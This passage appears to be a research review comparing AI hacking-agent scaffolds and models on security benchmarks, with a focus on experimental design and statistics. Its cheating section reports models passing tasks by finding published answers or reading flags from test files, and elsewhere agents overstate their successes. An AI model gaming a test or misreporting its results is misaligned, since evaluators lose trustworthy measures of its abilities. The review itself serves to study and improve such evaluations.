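
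### Three workers against one

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) provides the most direct test. David and Gervais also built MAPTA, the scaffold whose lead over Codex disappeared when Codex had a second pass. Their benchmark has 20 small vulnerable programs, ten web services and ten compiled from C, each with one flaw. For a validated detection, an agent had to name the kind of flaw and prove it with an attack that a checking program could confirm. They tested five agent designs with three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2), with and without the source code. Each combination ran once on each program, for a total of 600 runs. Prompts and tools stayed the same throughout, so no design had more security knowledge than another.

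| Design | Suspected flaws it can test | Validated detection | Cost per validated finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent workers | three full lists | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Planner plus a second branch | two | 51.7% | $0.155 |
| Single agent | one full list | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three agents that vote | two | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| Central planner | one | 36.7% | $0.115 |

The best design involves almost no coordination. Three workers with the same prompt examine the target without communicating, and each tests its own list of suspected flaws. The scaffold then returns a validated result, if there is one. This is close to running the single agent three times and keeping the best result.

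The central planner did worst, though planning itself may not be the cause. The planner lists suspected flaws, as the single agent does, but its scaffold tests only the top one, and the validator can't move on to the next. The single agent works down its list until something succeeds. Across the five designs, detection broadly rises with the number of suspected flaws a design can test. This explanation is an inference from how the designs work, because David and Gervais did not vary that number separately.

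Three attempts helped much less than expected from simple probability. If each worker had the single agent's 50.8% chance on every target and failed independently, all three would fail 12% of the time (0.492³). At least one would succeed 88% of the time, but the actual rate was 64.2%.

The shortfall arises because failures cluster on the same targets. An average of 50.8% mixes programs that the agent nearly always solves with others that it never solves, and three attempts at an impossible target are worth no more than one. Each of the 20 programs appears with and without source code, which gives 40 combinations. In 11 of them, no design succeeded with any model. Those 11 account for 33 of the 120 runs that each design made. The single agent's 61 successes all came from the other 87 runs, a rate of 70%. Three independent attempts at 70% would succeed 97% of the time, which comes to about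 85 successes, or 71% of all 120 runs. The three workers had 77. The 11 hopeless combinations therefore explain most of the gap between 88% and 64%, and differences in difficulty among the rest could explain what remains. (The estimate is slightly generous, since it picks out the hopeless combinations after seeing the results.)

Some of those failures came at the proof stage. On four of the C programs, agents given the source code named the right kind of flaw in 49 of 60 runs but never produced a proof that the checker accepted. More copies of the same agent would not have helped there. A better debugger or a checker that accepted a wider range of evidence might have helped, though the study tested neither.

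Each validated finding cost about two and a half times as much on average with three workers as with one, but the additional findings cost even more. The three workers made 16 more findings than the single agent for about $7.50 more in total, or about $0.47 per additional finding, which is eight times the single agent's average. Running one agent up to three times and stopping at the first success should be cheaper, because it avoids further attempts on targets the agent has already solved.

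Access to the source code mattered more than the choice of design. Validated detection was 67.0% with the code and 32.7% without it, a gap of 34 points. The gap between the best and worst designs was 27.5 points. Extra workers helped more when the code was hidden, adding 20 points to the single agent's result, compared with about 7 when it was visible.

These results come from programs of 15 to 44 lines, where a planner has almost nothing to do. They are good evidence that repeated attempts explain much of what a team of agents achieves on a small target, but they can't show whether coordination helps on a large network, where ARTEMIS had its lead.

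### Where more attempts stop helping

Simply repeating attempts soon yields little more. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a deliberately minimal agent 16 times on every task in three security benchmarks, with four openly available models. On average, it solved 21.4% of the tasks in one attempt, 28.0% within four and 29.5% within 16.

Fan and colleagues also ran scaffolds that security researchers had designed for these benchmarks, with the same models and four attempts. The single-agent scaffolds averaged 24.2% and the multi-agent ones 27.7%, so neither group did better overall than the minimal agent with the same number of attempts. But the multi-agent scaffolds led the minimal agent by about 4 points on CTF tasks and 7 points on real vulnerabilities that the agent had to discover itself, and trailed it by 14 points on a set of penetration tests. The multi-agent scaffolds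 also kept their default settings, so the limits on steps may have differed. Overall, these figures show no clear general benefit from expertise.

Changing the agent after each failure worked much better than rerunning it unchanged. In Fan and colleagues' main system, the model diagnoses a failed attempt and rewrites parts of its own scaffold, including its instructions and its notes on techniques. The system solved 43.0% of the tasks with at most 16 runs each, and used 17.5% fewer tokens than 16 runs of the unchanged agent. Many tasks evidently needed something that the minimal agent lacked, and the model could supply it without an expert's help. People still designed the procedure for diagnosing and rewriting, but they did not have to know how to hack each target.

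An earlier experiment with a weaker model suggests the same. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an agent less than $36 of computing time and no outside help. On a held-out part of InterCode-CTF, it improved by more than 40% relative to a single-attempt baseline of 58%. More attempts and more turns per attempt both helped, with diminishing returns. Letting the model revise its prompt after each failure worked better than plain repetition and took little extra computing.

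Wei and colleagues point out that this kind of search needs a reliable sign of success and a target that the agent can reset or copy. An attacker can't reset a live network, so they can spend money on preparing with a copy but can't buy more attempts at the live network.

Extra spending helps less in some kinds of security work. Kassianik and colleagues found that their agents solved more Cybench tasks with a larger budget, but that more money and more tool calls brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a test of defensive investigation. This may be because an investigator gets no flag to confirm a correct answer, but the experiment doesn't isolate that factor.

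Differences in effort can also look like differences in design when researchers compare general agents. Dhakal and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two other coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, before choosing Codex as their baseline. Codex solved 70 of the 104 XBOW tasks in each pass, while OpenCode averaged 55.5 and Pi 52. Those gaps are larger than MAPTA's 10-task lead over Codex, so MAPTA's lead would have looked much larger with OpenCode as the baseline. But OpenCode and Pi gave up earlier on many tasks and cost less than half as much per pass. Two OpenCode passes together cost about $24 and solved 67 tasks, three fewer than one Codex pass, which cost about $28.

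### Five scaffolds around one model

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone et al., 2026), from the Spanish security company Alias Robotics, compares complete scaffolds instead of variations on one. The company ran five scaffolds once each on 33 Cybench tasks, using its own model, alias2-mini. The scaffolds were three general coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Mistral Vibe), the company's security framework CAI, and GCAI, a small offshoot of CAI that a model had repeatedly rewritten.

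| Setup | Tasks solved out of 33 | Total cost | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 | 8,370 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 | 3,437 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 | 9,734 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 | 3,114 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 | 386 |
| All except Vibe, run separately | 17 | $8,841 | 21,927 |
| All except Vibe, sharing findings | 19 | $5,480 | 17,666 |

The general agents Claude Code and Codex solved twice as many tasks as CAI, a security agent, even though all three ran on a middling model. Such a model should benefit most from security engineering if that engineering mainly compensates for a model's weaknesses. The model did not come from Anthropic or OpenAI, so it is unlikely that Claude Code and Codex won because their developers had trained the model to work with them, which is a possible explanation in many other comparisons.

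However, CAI had a serious handicap because it stops after 100 turns or once a run has cost $10, whereas Claude Code runs cost an average of $155 per task and Codex runs $52. The paper's task-by-task list shows eleven CAI runs that ended at costs between $9.41 and $9.87, which suggests that the limit cut them short. CAI also gave the model a small set of permitted tools instead of a free shell. The experiment can't separate the effect of these restrictions from that of CAI's security engineering.

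The paper's figures also conflict. A $10 limit on each of 33 runs allows at most $330, less than half of CAI's reported cost of $727. In another table, CAI solves 19 tasks, Codex 20 and Claude Code 18, which would put the security framework almost level with the best general agent. The lower results are labelled "post-fix anti-cheat", so the higher ones may date from before Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues stopped agents from finding the flags in files. They do not explain the difference, so CAI's last place is less certain than the main table suggests.

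Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the best scaffold is a combination of different ones. Four scaffolds together solved 17 tasks, two more than the best one alone. But using four scaffolds also means making four attempts. In a separate test with different limits, the same model solved 16 of these tasks in three attempts, so most of the benefit of combining scaffolds might come from repeated attempts. When the team ran the four scaffolds again in parallel, without communication between them, they again solved 17 tasks, but one of the tasks was different. With only 33 tasks and one run each, a difference of two could be due to luck.

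The total of 19 came from a setup in which the scaffolds could post findings to a shared file. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list five tasks gained compared with the run without communication. CAI solved three of them without reading or writing any posts, so sharing can't have helped it, and chance is the likelier explanation. The five gains and one reported loss should also bring the total to 21, not 19. Running Codex three times on every task would have been a natural comparison, and would have cost about $5,100, slightly less than the shared setup.

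Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used a mid-capability model, which limits what their experiment can show about stronger ones. They chose it partly because it can run on a customer's own computers. They also argue that a frontier model would solve all the easier tasks and so reduce the differences between scaffolds. Their choice is sensible if the aim is to make those differences visible, but they accept that frontier models may "smooth over scaffold differences". They expect scaffolds to matter more again on harder tasks.

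Alias Robotics has an interest in the outcome because it makes the model, CAI, and the system that combines the scaffolds. The company benefits from the finding that combinations win. The finding that its own framework came last is somewhat easier to believe, despite the conflicting figures, because it goes against the company's interest.

### General advice and specific facts

Neither of these comparisons varied security knowledge while keeping everything else the same. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment that did. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 CTF tasks, three times each, with four amounts of written guidance. The shortest guidance described only the tools, in 55 lines. The longest had 4,147 lines and included attack templates, a procedure for solving tasks and lessons from earlier attempts.

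The success rate rose from 77.8% with the least guidance to 86.7% with the most. This 8.9-point difference is four successes out of 45, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.8 to +24.6 points, so the guidance could have been useless or very useful. On one task that depended on measuring response times, the agent failed all three attempts without guidance and succeeded twice with the attack templates. With all the guidance, it succeeded only once, because the lessons from earlier attempts led it to use an unsuitable technique.

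Chacko and colleagues suggest that good tools make advice less necessary. If a debugger immediately returns a clear, structured result, the model can correct its own mistakes without instructions on how to avoid them. This is plausible, but the agent already solved more than three quarters of its attempts with minimal guidance, which left little room for improvement. The experiment also didn't include worse tools, which would be needed to test the explanation.

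*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect from a different kind of knowledge, a library of exploit templates that people had already verified. The team tested two open-source hacking agents on 70 known web vulnerabilities, with and without the library. If an agent failed to identify the vulnerability, the team told it which one it was, so that a poor search wouldn't hide its ability to exploit the flaw. The library raised the rate of successful exploitation by 20 to 23 percentage points in all four combinations of agent and model. With GPT-5 in one of the agents, the success rate rose from 54.3% to 77.1%.

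This is strong evidence that capable models still benefit from built-in knowledge. But a verified template for a known flaw is more like part of the answer than general hacking expertise. The library also helped agents identify the vulnerabilities, raising the share they found from 46–61% to at least 80%, which suggests that it contained facts about the specific flaws in the test. The test cases came from public collections, so an agent with internet access might find such facts itself.

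The two experiments suggest that specific facts help agents more than general advice does. This is an inference, because the experiments used different tasks and agents, but it agrees with a prediction by Chacko and colleagues, who expect written knowledge to help most when agents can't get it from the environment.

### Which components are likely to last

We can use these results to roughly judge each of the five components of a scaffold. None of the experiments tested a component across several generations of models, so every forecast below is an inference from what the component did and why.

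Of the tools and environment a scaffold provides, access and a place to run code are the most likely to stay useful, because training can't replace them. The large effect of source code in David and Gervais' experiment fits this, and a target that the agent can reset makes repeated attempts possible. But general agents can usually have the same access, so it probably won't give engineered scaffolds a lasting lead, except where only their owners can provide it.

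Special command syntax is likely to become less useful. Model providers now supply the structured format that helped Palisade's agent solve eight more tasks, and in CyberEvolver the model writes its own rules for using the shell reliably. A company that spends months perfecting such rules risks doing work that the next model will make unnecessary or that the current model could do itself.

The prescribed steps and assigned roles in control flow also seem likely to become less useful as models improve. The central planner, which followed a narrow route, did worse than a single agent that could work through its own list, and three identical workers beat every design with distinct roles. However, David and Gervais gave some roles different names but the same prompt, which weakens the evidence against specialist roles. Dividing up a large target and keeping track of what agents have found may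 stay useful for longer, because a better model doesn't reduce the amount of code or the number of machines.

Control flow may also still affect token use after it stops affecting success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the choice of harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by up to 40 times, but success rates by at most 8 points with the same model. Each harness also tended to fail in its own way, such as by idling or running out of turns, whichever model it ran. These were software tasks, so the figures may not carry over to hacking, but they suggest that a new model won't automatically make an inefficient loop efficient.

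General security advice about how to look for common flaws will probably become less useful, because it is widely published and models learn it in training. Facts about a particular target should stay useful longer, especially if they are private or newer than the model. The exploit templates that Yu and colleagues used are somewhere in between. They helped two recent models a great deal, but later models may learn public templates or look them up. Microsoft's plugins don't face that risk because they are for unpublished code.

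Budget will almost certainly still matter, as Sutton's argument implies, but how much it helps depends on the task. The first few attempts help most, and further ones add little unless the agent changes its approach. As models improve, one attempt will be enough for more of today's tasks, and users will spend the extra budget on harder ones. Budget is the component least specific to engineered scaffolds, since any customer can pay for another run of a general agent.

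Independent checks become more valuable as the number of attempts grows. If David and Gervais' scaffold had picked one of its three workers at random, it would have done no better on average than a single agent. The whole 13-point gain depended on identifying which worker had succeeded. A CTF benchmark already includes that check, but on a real system someone has to build it.

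## Whether the published studies can show a trend across model generations

Most studies of hacking agents lack at least one of the four results needed to measure how much a scaffold's advantage shrinks as models improve. Either side can therefore assume that the missing results would match its prediction.

### Which comparisons are missing

The table counts a cell as filled if the study gives a score for it, even when budgets or tasks differed between cells.

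| Study | Older model, general agent | Older model, engineered scaffold | Newer model, general agent | Newer model, engineered scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW's tests of GPT-5 | no | yes | no | yes |
| depthfirst | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Bouchari and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | yes | yes | no second model | no second model |
| Deng and colleagues | no | yes, five systems | no | yes, the same five |
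| Dhakal and colleagues | yes | yes, MAPTA | yes | yes, but PentestGPT v2 |

Running the planner design 90 times with GPT-4.1 would fill the gap in Bouchari and colleagues' study, where the plain Executor can stand in for the general agent. This would cost about $130 if each run cost as much as their Executor runs with that model.

Dhakal and colleagues report a number for every cell. MAPTA led plain Codex by 9.6 points with GPT-5, and PentestGPT v2 led it by 5.2 points with GPT-5.2. Because these are two different engineered systems, the smaller lead might only mean that PentestGPT v2 is the weaker design, rather than that engineered scaffolds lose their advantage as models improve.

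Deng and colleagues argue that the benefits of scaffolds erode as models improve. They ran five engineered systems on the XBOW tasks with GPT-4o and then with GPT-5. Success rates ranged from 27% to 39% with the older model and from 40% to 49% with the newer one. The best system's relative lead over the worst halved, from 44% to 22.5%, but the gap in percentage points only fell from 12 to 9. When the team retested four of the five systems with GPT-5.2, the gap was 9 points without extended reasoning and 11 with it, so it did not keep shrinking. This gap also compares the engineered systems only with each other, and all five could gain or lose ground against a general agent without changing it.

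Anthropic's work with Incalmo comes close to a full comparison of older and newer models with and without a scaffold. Incalmo is a toolkit that lets a model give high-level commands, such as moving to another machine, and carries out the exploitation for it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models using Incalmo completed multi-stage attacks on nine of ten simulated networks, while none of the tested models completed one on any network without it. Anthropic has also compared three setups on one attack. Claude Sonnet 3.5 with only a shell stopped before finding any targets, but it succeeded with Incalmo because the toolkit supplied the exploit. Sonnet 4.5 with only a shell recognised the vulnerable software on its own. This shows the newer model catching up without the scaffold, but the comparison did not include Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo, so it cannot show whether the toolkit would still give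 that model an advantage.

The ARTEMIS experiment does not establish that Incalmo, a toolkit that greatly improved an older model's results, holds back newer models. GPT-5 found nothing when run in Incalmo but made valid findings in Codex. However, Anthropic notes that some of Incalmo's tools were written for the simulated networks and that real networks would need new ones. GPT-5 may have failed because Incalmo's tools didn't suit the network, in which case an older model would have failed too.

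Larger comparisons of models often leave out engineered scaffolds. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, for example, runs many models in general harnesses and gives none of them specialised security tools.

### A study that fills all four cells

*From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three hacking systems with both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. In each of the 20 tasks, the agent was told of a publicly known vulnerability in a running web service and had to provide proof of exploiting it, such as the contents of a particular file. The agents had no access to source code. Each system attempted every task three times with each model.

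PentestAgent is the closest of the three to a general agent. It is a small loop in which the model plans, runs shell commands and keeps notes. EnIGMA adds the interactive tools that once gave it the record on InterCode-CTF. PentestGPT organises the work in a tree of tasks and relies on a person to run the commands it suggests. The systems reported success in 132 of the 360 runs, but the researchers read every run and accepted only 69 of those successes. Each cell of the table gives the number of accepted successes out of 60 runs.

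| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PentestAgent | 10.0% | 31.7% |
| EnIGMA | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| EnIGMA's advantage over PentestAgent | +11.7 points | −11.7 points |
| PentestGPT | 6.7% | 25.0% |
| PentestGPT's advantage over PentestAgent | −3.3 points | −6.7 points |

EnIGMA, a security scaffold, helped an older model but left a newer one worse off than a simple loop would, a swing of 23 points in the scaffold's advantage. People who expect general agents to win predict this kind of reversal, and this result is the closest thing they have to direct evidence.

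The failed runs suggest why. With GPT-5.1, PentestAgent repeated its own mistakes within a run in 39% of its failures, down from 76% with GPT-4.1. EnIGMA still strayed from the relevant line of attack in 88% of its failures and treated weak evidence as success in 90%. Yu and colleagues think its interactive style may keep the model refining an approach that was wrong from the start. They did not remove EnIGMA's components one at a time, so this remains a plausible guess.

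The result is less certain than it looks in the table. If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the swing would be about −44 to −3 points, which barely excludes zero. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which widens the true interval, although using the same tasks in every cell tends to narrow it. Each system also kept its default settings, so budgets differed.

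PentestAgent is itself a hacking agent, though a minimal one, and EnIGMA was built for CTF tasks, not for attacking web services. EnIGMA also had no advantage to lose in partial progress. With GPT-4.1, it completed an average of 44% of the steps needed for a successful attack, compared with PentestAgent's 47%.

PentestGPT was also engineered for older models, yet it gained 18 points from the upgrade, almost as much as PentestAgent's 22. The reversal may therefore have more to do with EnIGMA, or with these 20 tasks, than with engineered scaffolds in general.

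### Models of different strength from the same year

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) compared four models of very different ability that security teams might choose between today. The models searched a company's real codebase for unpublished vulnerabilities. In the simplest setup, the prompt only asked for security flaws. An engineered prompt added a role, a table of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false alarms. A third setup added a map of the program showing which functions call each other and where outside data enters. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs.

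| Model | Simple prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and program map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise the difference between the simple prompt and the full setup. Weighted by severity, the gain from the full setup was 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5. These percentages fall partly because stronger models start from a higher base. Without weighting, the full setup added a similar number of findings for each of the three weaker models (12.5, 11.5 and 14.5) and none for GPT-5.5.

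With the engineered prompt alone, the gain instead rose and then fell as models improved. The prompt added 8 findings for the weakest model (Gemma), 41 for GLM, 19 for Composer and 6.5 for GPT-5.5. Two generations are therefore too few to establish a trend, because comparing only Gemma with GLM would suggest that scaffolds matter more as models improve, and comparing only GLM with GPT-5.5 would suggest the opposite. Hu and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with DeepSeek models on software repair. They suggest that a weak model can't use a complex harness reliably, while a strong one solves many tasks without it.

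These figures are rough because a model's count with the simple prompt could shift by a third between runs. The models also come from different companies, and even the simple setup kept an engineered step that picked out suspicious files. In a repeat of the test on 21 CyberGym programs, the program map added one or two successes for each model, with no visible trend.

### Benchmarks near their limits

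The ceiling on scores already limits the lead a scaffold can show on the benchmarks in these studies. On the XBOW tasks, plain Codex averaged 92.3% per pass with GPT-5.5, so a scaffold could lead it by at most 7.7 points. MAPTA's lead with GPT-5 was 9.6 points, so comparing the two leads would show a decline even if the scaffold solved every task with GPT-5.5.

Cybench is in a similar position. Anthropic called it "saturated" after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly 100% of the tasks, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's own test of Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty tasks, with one attempt of up to 30 minutes each, the best model solved 20 without cheating. The room left for higher scores depends on the time limit, the number of attempts and whether anyone checks how the agent got its answers.

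The best published results for general systems on CyberGym are about 84%, so an engineered system can lead by at most 16 points. ExploitBench left more room for a lead when Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview, which reached the highest level on about half the flaws. Newer models may have reduced that room.

ExploitBench also has the reverse problem, because every other model scored zero at that level in the same harness. A scaffold could bring an older model much closer to a working exploit without changing its score. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) had the same problem in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, where they collected 22 real thefts from programs that hold money on a blockchain, all of which happened after the release of every model they tested. None of 110 attempts reproduced a theft from start to finish, so comparing scaffolds on those thefts would have shown no difference.

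A nearly solved benchmark can still provide useful results besides success rates. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that different scaffolds failed on different tasks in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. Choosing the best scaffold for each task would have given both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 a perfect score. Hacking benchmarks could similarly show which tasks a model solves only with a particular scaffold, and at what cost, even if that scaffold's overall lead is small.

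### Old scaffolds with new models

EnIGMA dates from 2024, and Yu and colleagues changed almost nothing except the model. This makes it easier to attribute the difference in results to the model, but it also means the scaffold was tested on a model its designers never worked with. They may have written its prompts to suit older models, and a few days of adjustment might have made up the loss.

Whether that is unfair depends on what the comparison is used to decide. A company that bought a scaffold and doesn't plan to maintain it needs to know how well the unchanged version works with the next model. A company deciding whether to keep paying security engineers needs to know how well a version updated by those engineers works. An unchanged scaffold could lose its whole advantage while an updated one kept it.

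Anthropic and OpenAI also tune their general agents, Claude Code and Codex, through constant updates. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that testing only GPT models may have favoured Codex, which OpenAI designed around them. If researchers pair each new model with the latest version of its developer's agent but leave the security scaffold unchanged, their results will reflect the agent's updates as well as any effect of the model.

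The baseline can also be too weak, as Deng and colleagues' basic shell loop was. A team that used that loop for the older model and Codex for the newer one would find a large drop in the scaffold's advantage that came entirely from the better baseline.

### Cheating and remembered solutions

An agent can pass a security task without solving it, by finding a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. To measure how often this happens, Kouremetis and colleagues at the AI security company Dreadnode ran 22 models from seven providers on the 23 Cybench tasks. They used the same agent for every model, with a shell and web search. Each model attempted each task under three conditions: no instruction about cheating, a brief request to solve the task legitimately, and a strict warning that cheating would count as failure.

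This produced 1,518 recorded attempts, of which the team excluded 23 because one model had stopped without trying. A language model read each record, and a program looked for suspicious patterns. Where the two disagreed, the language model checked the record again, and a person settled the remaining cases.

Without an instruction against cheating, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, so only 26.1% of attempts passed without it. Models cheated, successfully or not, in 33.0% of attempts, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The brief request reduced the share of attempts with cheating to 18.6%, and the strict warning reduced it to 8.5%.

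Earlier audits found far less cheating, with one reporting it in about 0.3% of Cybench logs and another in 3.4% of successful attempts. Dreadnode counted more kinds of behaviour, included failed attempts and tested agents that hadn't been told not to cheat, so the figures don't measure quite the same thing. Models that cheat on a task can also sometimes solve it without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks when it wasn't told not to cheat, only 8 of them cleanly, but after a brief request not to cheat it passed 20, all cleanly.

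The results for three successive versions of Claude Opus show how cheating can distort a trend. The table gives the number of tasks out of 23.

| Model | All passes, no instruction | Clean passes, no instruction | Clean passes, brief request | Clean passes, strict warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |

Across these versions, the model appears to stay level, get worse, improve, or hold steady and then slip, depending on the column. Each cell is a single run through the tasks, so chance explains some of the variation. But the newer models did get their answers differently, which the total number of passes doesn't show.

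The audit ran every model in the same agent, so it does not show which kind of scaffold gains most from cheating. The one with freer access probably does. Suppose a general agent and an engineered scaffold can each solve 50 of 100 tasks honestly. If the general agent has an open internet connection and finds published answers to 20 of the others, it scores 70, while the engineered scaffold, limited to approved tools, stays at 50. The engineered scaffold would appear 20 points worse despite equal skill. The bias can also favour the engineered scaffold, for instance if its library of past exploits contains solutions to the test.

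Blocking the internet does not remove what a model remembers from training. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) traced some inflated scores in Endor Labs' tests to models that recalled the published fix for a flaw, and others to answers that had leaked into the agent's workspace. A newer model may also remember more of an old benchmark, in which case both agents solve the same extra tasks and the gap between them narrows for a reason unrelated to hacking skill. Peng and colleagues' fresh cases avoid this problem, but their zero can't be attributed to lost memory alone, because the fresh tasks were also harder and came without hints.

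### What a decisive experiment would look like

An experiment that could settle the question would run at least three generations of one developer's models in both a general agent and an engineered scaffold. Starace (2026) found in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that, on general assistant tasks, the benefit of a multi-agent scaffold depended more on the model's family than on its capability. If the models came from different developers, a difference between families could therefore be mistaken for a trend across generations.

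The study should test two versions of the engineered scaffold, one left unchanged and one updated for each model. Engineers would get the same hours and practice tasks for updating the second version as for tuning the general agent. Every agent would have the same token limit, and an agent that stopped early could start again until it reached that limit. Token prices change between generations, so the researchers should also report results at equal cost.

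The tasks would have to be newer than every model in the experiment. A pilot study should check that the oldest model solves some of them and the newest fails some. Both kinds of agent would need the same internet access, and someone outside the team should read a sample of the successful runs. Yu and colleagues rejected almost half the successes their systems reported, so the agents' own reports can't replace that review.

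Each combination of model and harness also needs repeated runs, because differences between runs of the same combination show how much a scaffold's advantage could appear to shrink by chance. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses a balanced design, in which every model runs in every harness the same number of times, to separate these differences from the interaction between model and harness.

### Why 30 tasks are not enough

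Suppose each of the four cells has a true success rate near 50%, and the agents attempt 30 tasks once per cell. The variance of one cell's score is 0.5 × 0.5 / 30, or 0.0083. The change in the advantage combines four such scores, so if they are independent its variance is four times as large, 0.033. The standard error is the square root of that, about 18 percentage points, which makes the 95% margin of error about 36 points. If the advantage truly shrank by ten points, the experiment would detect the change only about 9% of the time.

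Giving every cell the same tasks reduces the margin of error, because a hard task lowers all the scores together. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) gives a realistic idea of how much. It compared two general agents, Claude Code and OpenCode, with the same model on 70 matched attempts. Only Claude Code succeeded in 17 and only OpenCode in 6, so the outcomes differed in about a third of cases. If outcomes differed that often in each generation, the change in advantage between two generations would still have a margin of error of 28 points with 30 tasks.

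Repeated runs reduce the noise further. When Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5 twice, 22 of the 104 tasks changed between solved and unsolved. This implies about half the variance of a single run's score comes from chance differences between runs, which can be reduced by averaging more runs. The rest comes from differences between tasks, which only more tasks can reduce. Combining the two studies gives rough estimates for several designs.

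| Tasks | Runs per task in each cell | Margin of error for the change | Chance of detecting a ten-point change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, different in each cell | 1 | ±36 points | 9% |
| 30, the same in each cell | 1 | ±28 points | 11% |
| 30, the same in each cell | 5 | ±19 points | 18% |
| 210, the same in each cell | 5 | ±7 points | 80% |
| 480, the same in each cell | 1 | ±7 points | 80% |

The estimates would change with the tasks and agents, but an experiment with 30 tasks would still be too small. Outside security, *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking rules in five harnesses. Even with 156 cases for each combination, the evidence that the harness affected some models more than others was inconclusive (p = 0.07).

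Computing costs are not the main obstacle, at least for short tasks. Testing three model generations in two scaffolds, with five runs on each of 210 tasks, would take 6,300 runs. Adding the updated version of the engineered scaffold would bring the total to 9,450. Deng and colleagues made 10,620 runs for an estimated $2,760.

Fresh tasks are harder to collect. Peng and colleagues gathered their 22 cases in about three weeks. At that rate, collecting 210 would take more than six months, and by then the newest model in the experiment would probably be a generation behind.

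## How to divide credit between the people who build scaffolds and the models

An experiment that tested an older and a newer model, each with and without the engineered scaffold, would show how much the scaffold adds to each model. It wouldn't settle who deserves the credit when the newer model succeeds in the engineered scaffold, because the success depended on both. Companies and journalists often write that "the AI found the flaw", which can mean at least three different things.

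### What "the model did it" can mean

The claim that no human acted during the run can be settled with a complete log. The claim that the same model would have got the same result in a general agent, without the engineered scaffold, has to be tested with another run, preferably several. The claim that the model supplied the decisive ideas, such as where to look and how to combine several small weaknesses, requires a judgement about which ideas were decisive, and two experts could read the same log and disagree.

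AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a case in which the three claims diverge. Over two weeks, the institute's staff used several models and three methods to look for security mistakes in a test copy of their own research platform. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or steal credentials.

| Method | What people did | Result |
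|---|---|---|
| Reading the source code | Asked a commercial coding agent for a security review | The most reports rated high or critical, many of them minor or not exploitable |
| Autonomous probing | Built an agent in AISI's evaluation framework, Inspect, and gave it a starting point and a goal on the running platform | A serious misconfiguration that takes five steps to exploit |
| Supervised probing | A security researcher directed a commercial coding agent, approved every action and followed up the best leads by hand | The same misconfiguration |

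The model did it in the first sense only in the autonomous run, where no human acted. In the supervised run, a researcher approved every action. But that run didn't use the agent AISI had built, which is some evidence that the model would get the same result without it. It isn't proof, because the researcher may have contributed whatever the agent had.

AISI's engineers could follow the five steps but found them unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed them. This suggests the model supplied the decisive idea in the autonomous run. In the supervised run, the idea could have come from the model or the researcher. How much credit the model gets for finding the same flaw therefore depends on which run and which claim people mean.

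AISI concludes that the two methods with more human investment gave more conclusive and actionable results. Those methods also let the model test suspected vulnerabilities on a running platform, which the code review did not, so access to the platform, rather than human engineering, could explain the whole difference. Similarly, XBOW's agents did worse without the running website than without its source code.

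The code review was the easiest method to start but took the most human time. Experienced engineers had to work out which reports mattered, since some described deliberate design choices and others described problems that AISI had already dealt with elsewhere in the code. The models were cheap by comparison. One of them found the five-step attack for under £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens.

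### Dividing the gain with the Shapley value

In the invented table, the older model scores 30% in the general agent and 50% in the engineered scaffold, and the newer model scores 80% and 90%. The best combination scores 60 points more than the worst. If the scaffold comes first, it adds 20 of those points and the model upgrade adds 40, but if the upgrade comes first, it adds 50 and the scaffold adds only 10. Both orders end at 90%, so we can't tell from the final score which split is right.

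The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

| Order | Scaffold | Model upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold first | 20 points | 40 points |
| Model first | 10 points | 50 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15 points | 45 points |

The other 30 points of the final score lie outside the division, because the older model already achieved them in the general agent.

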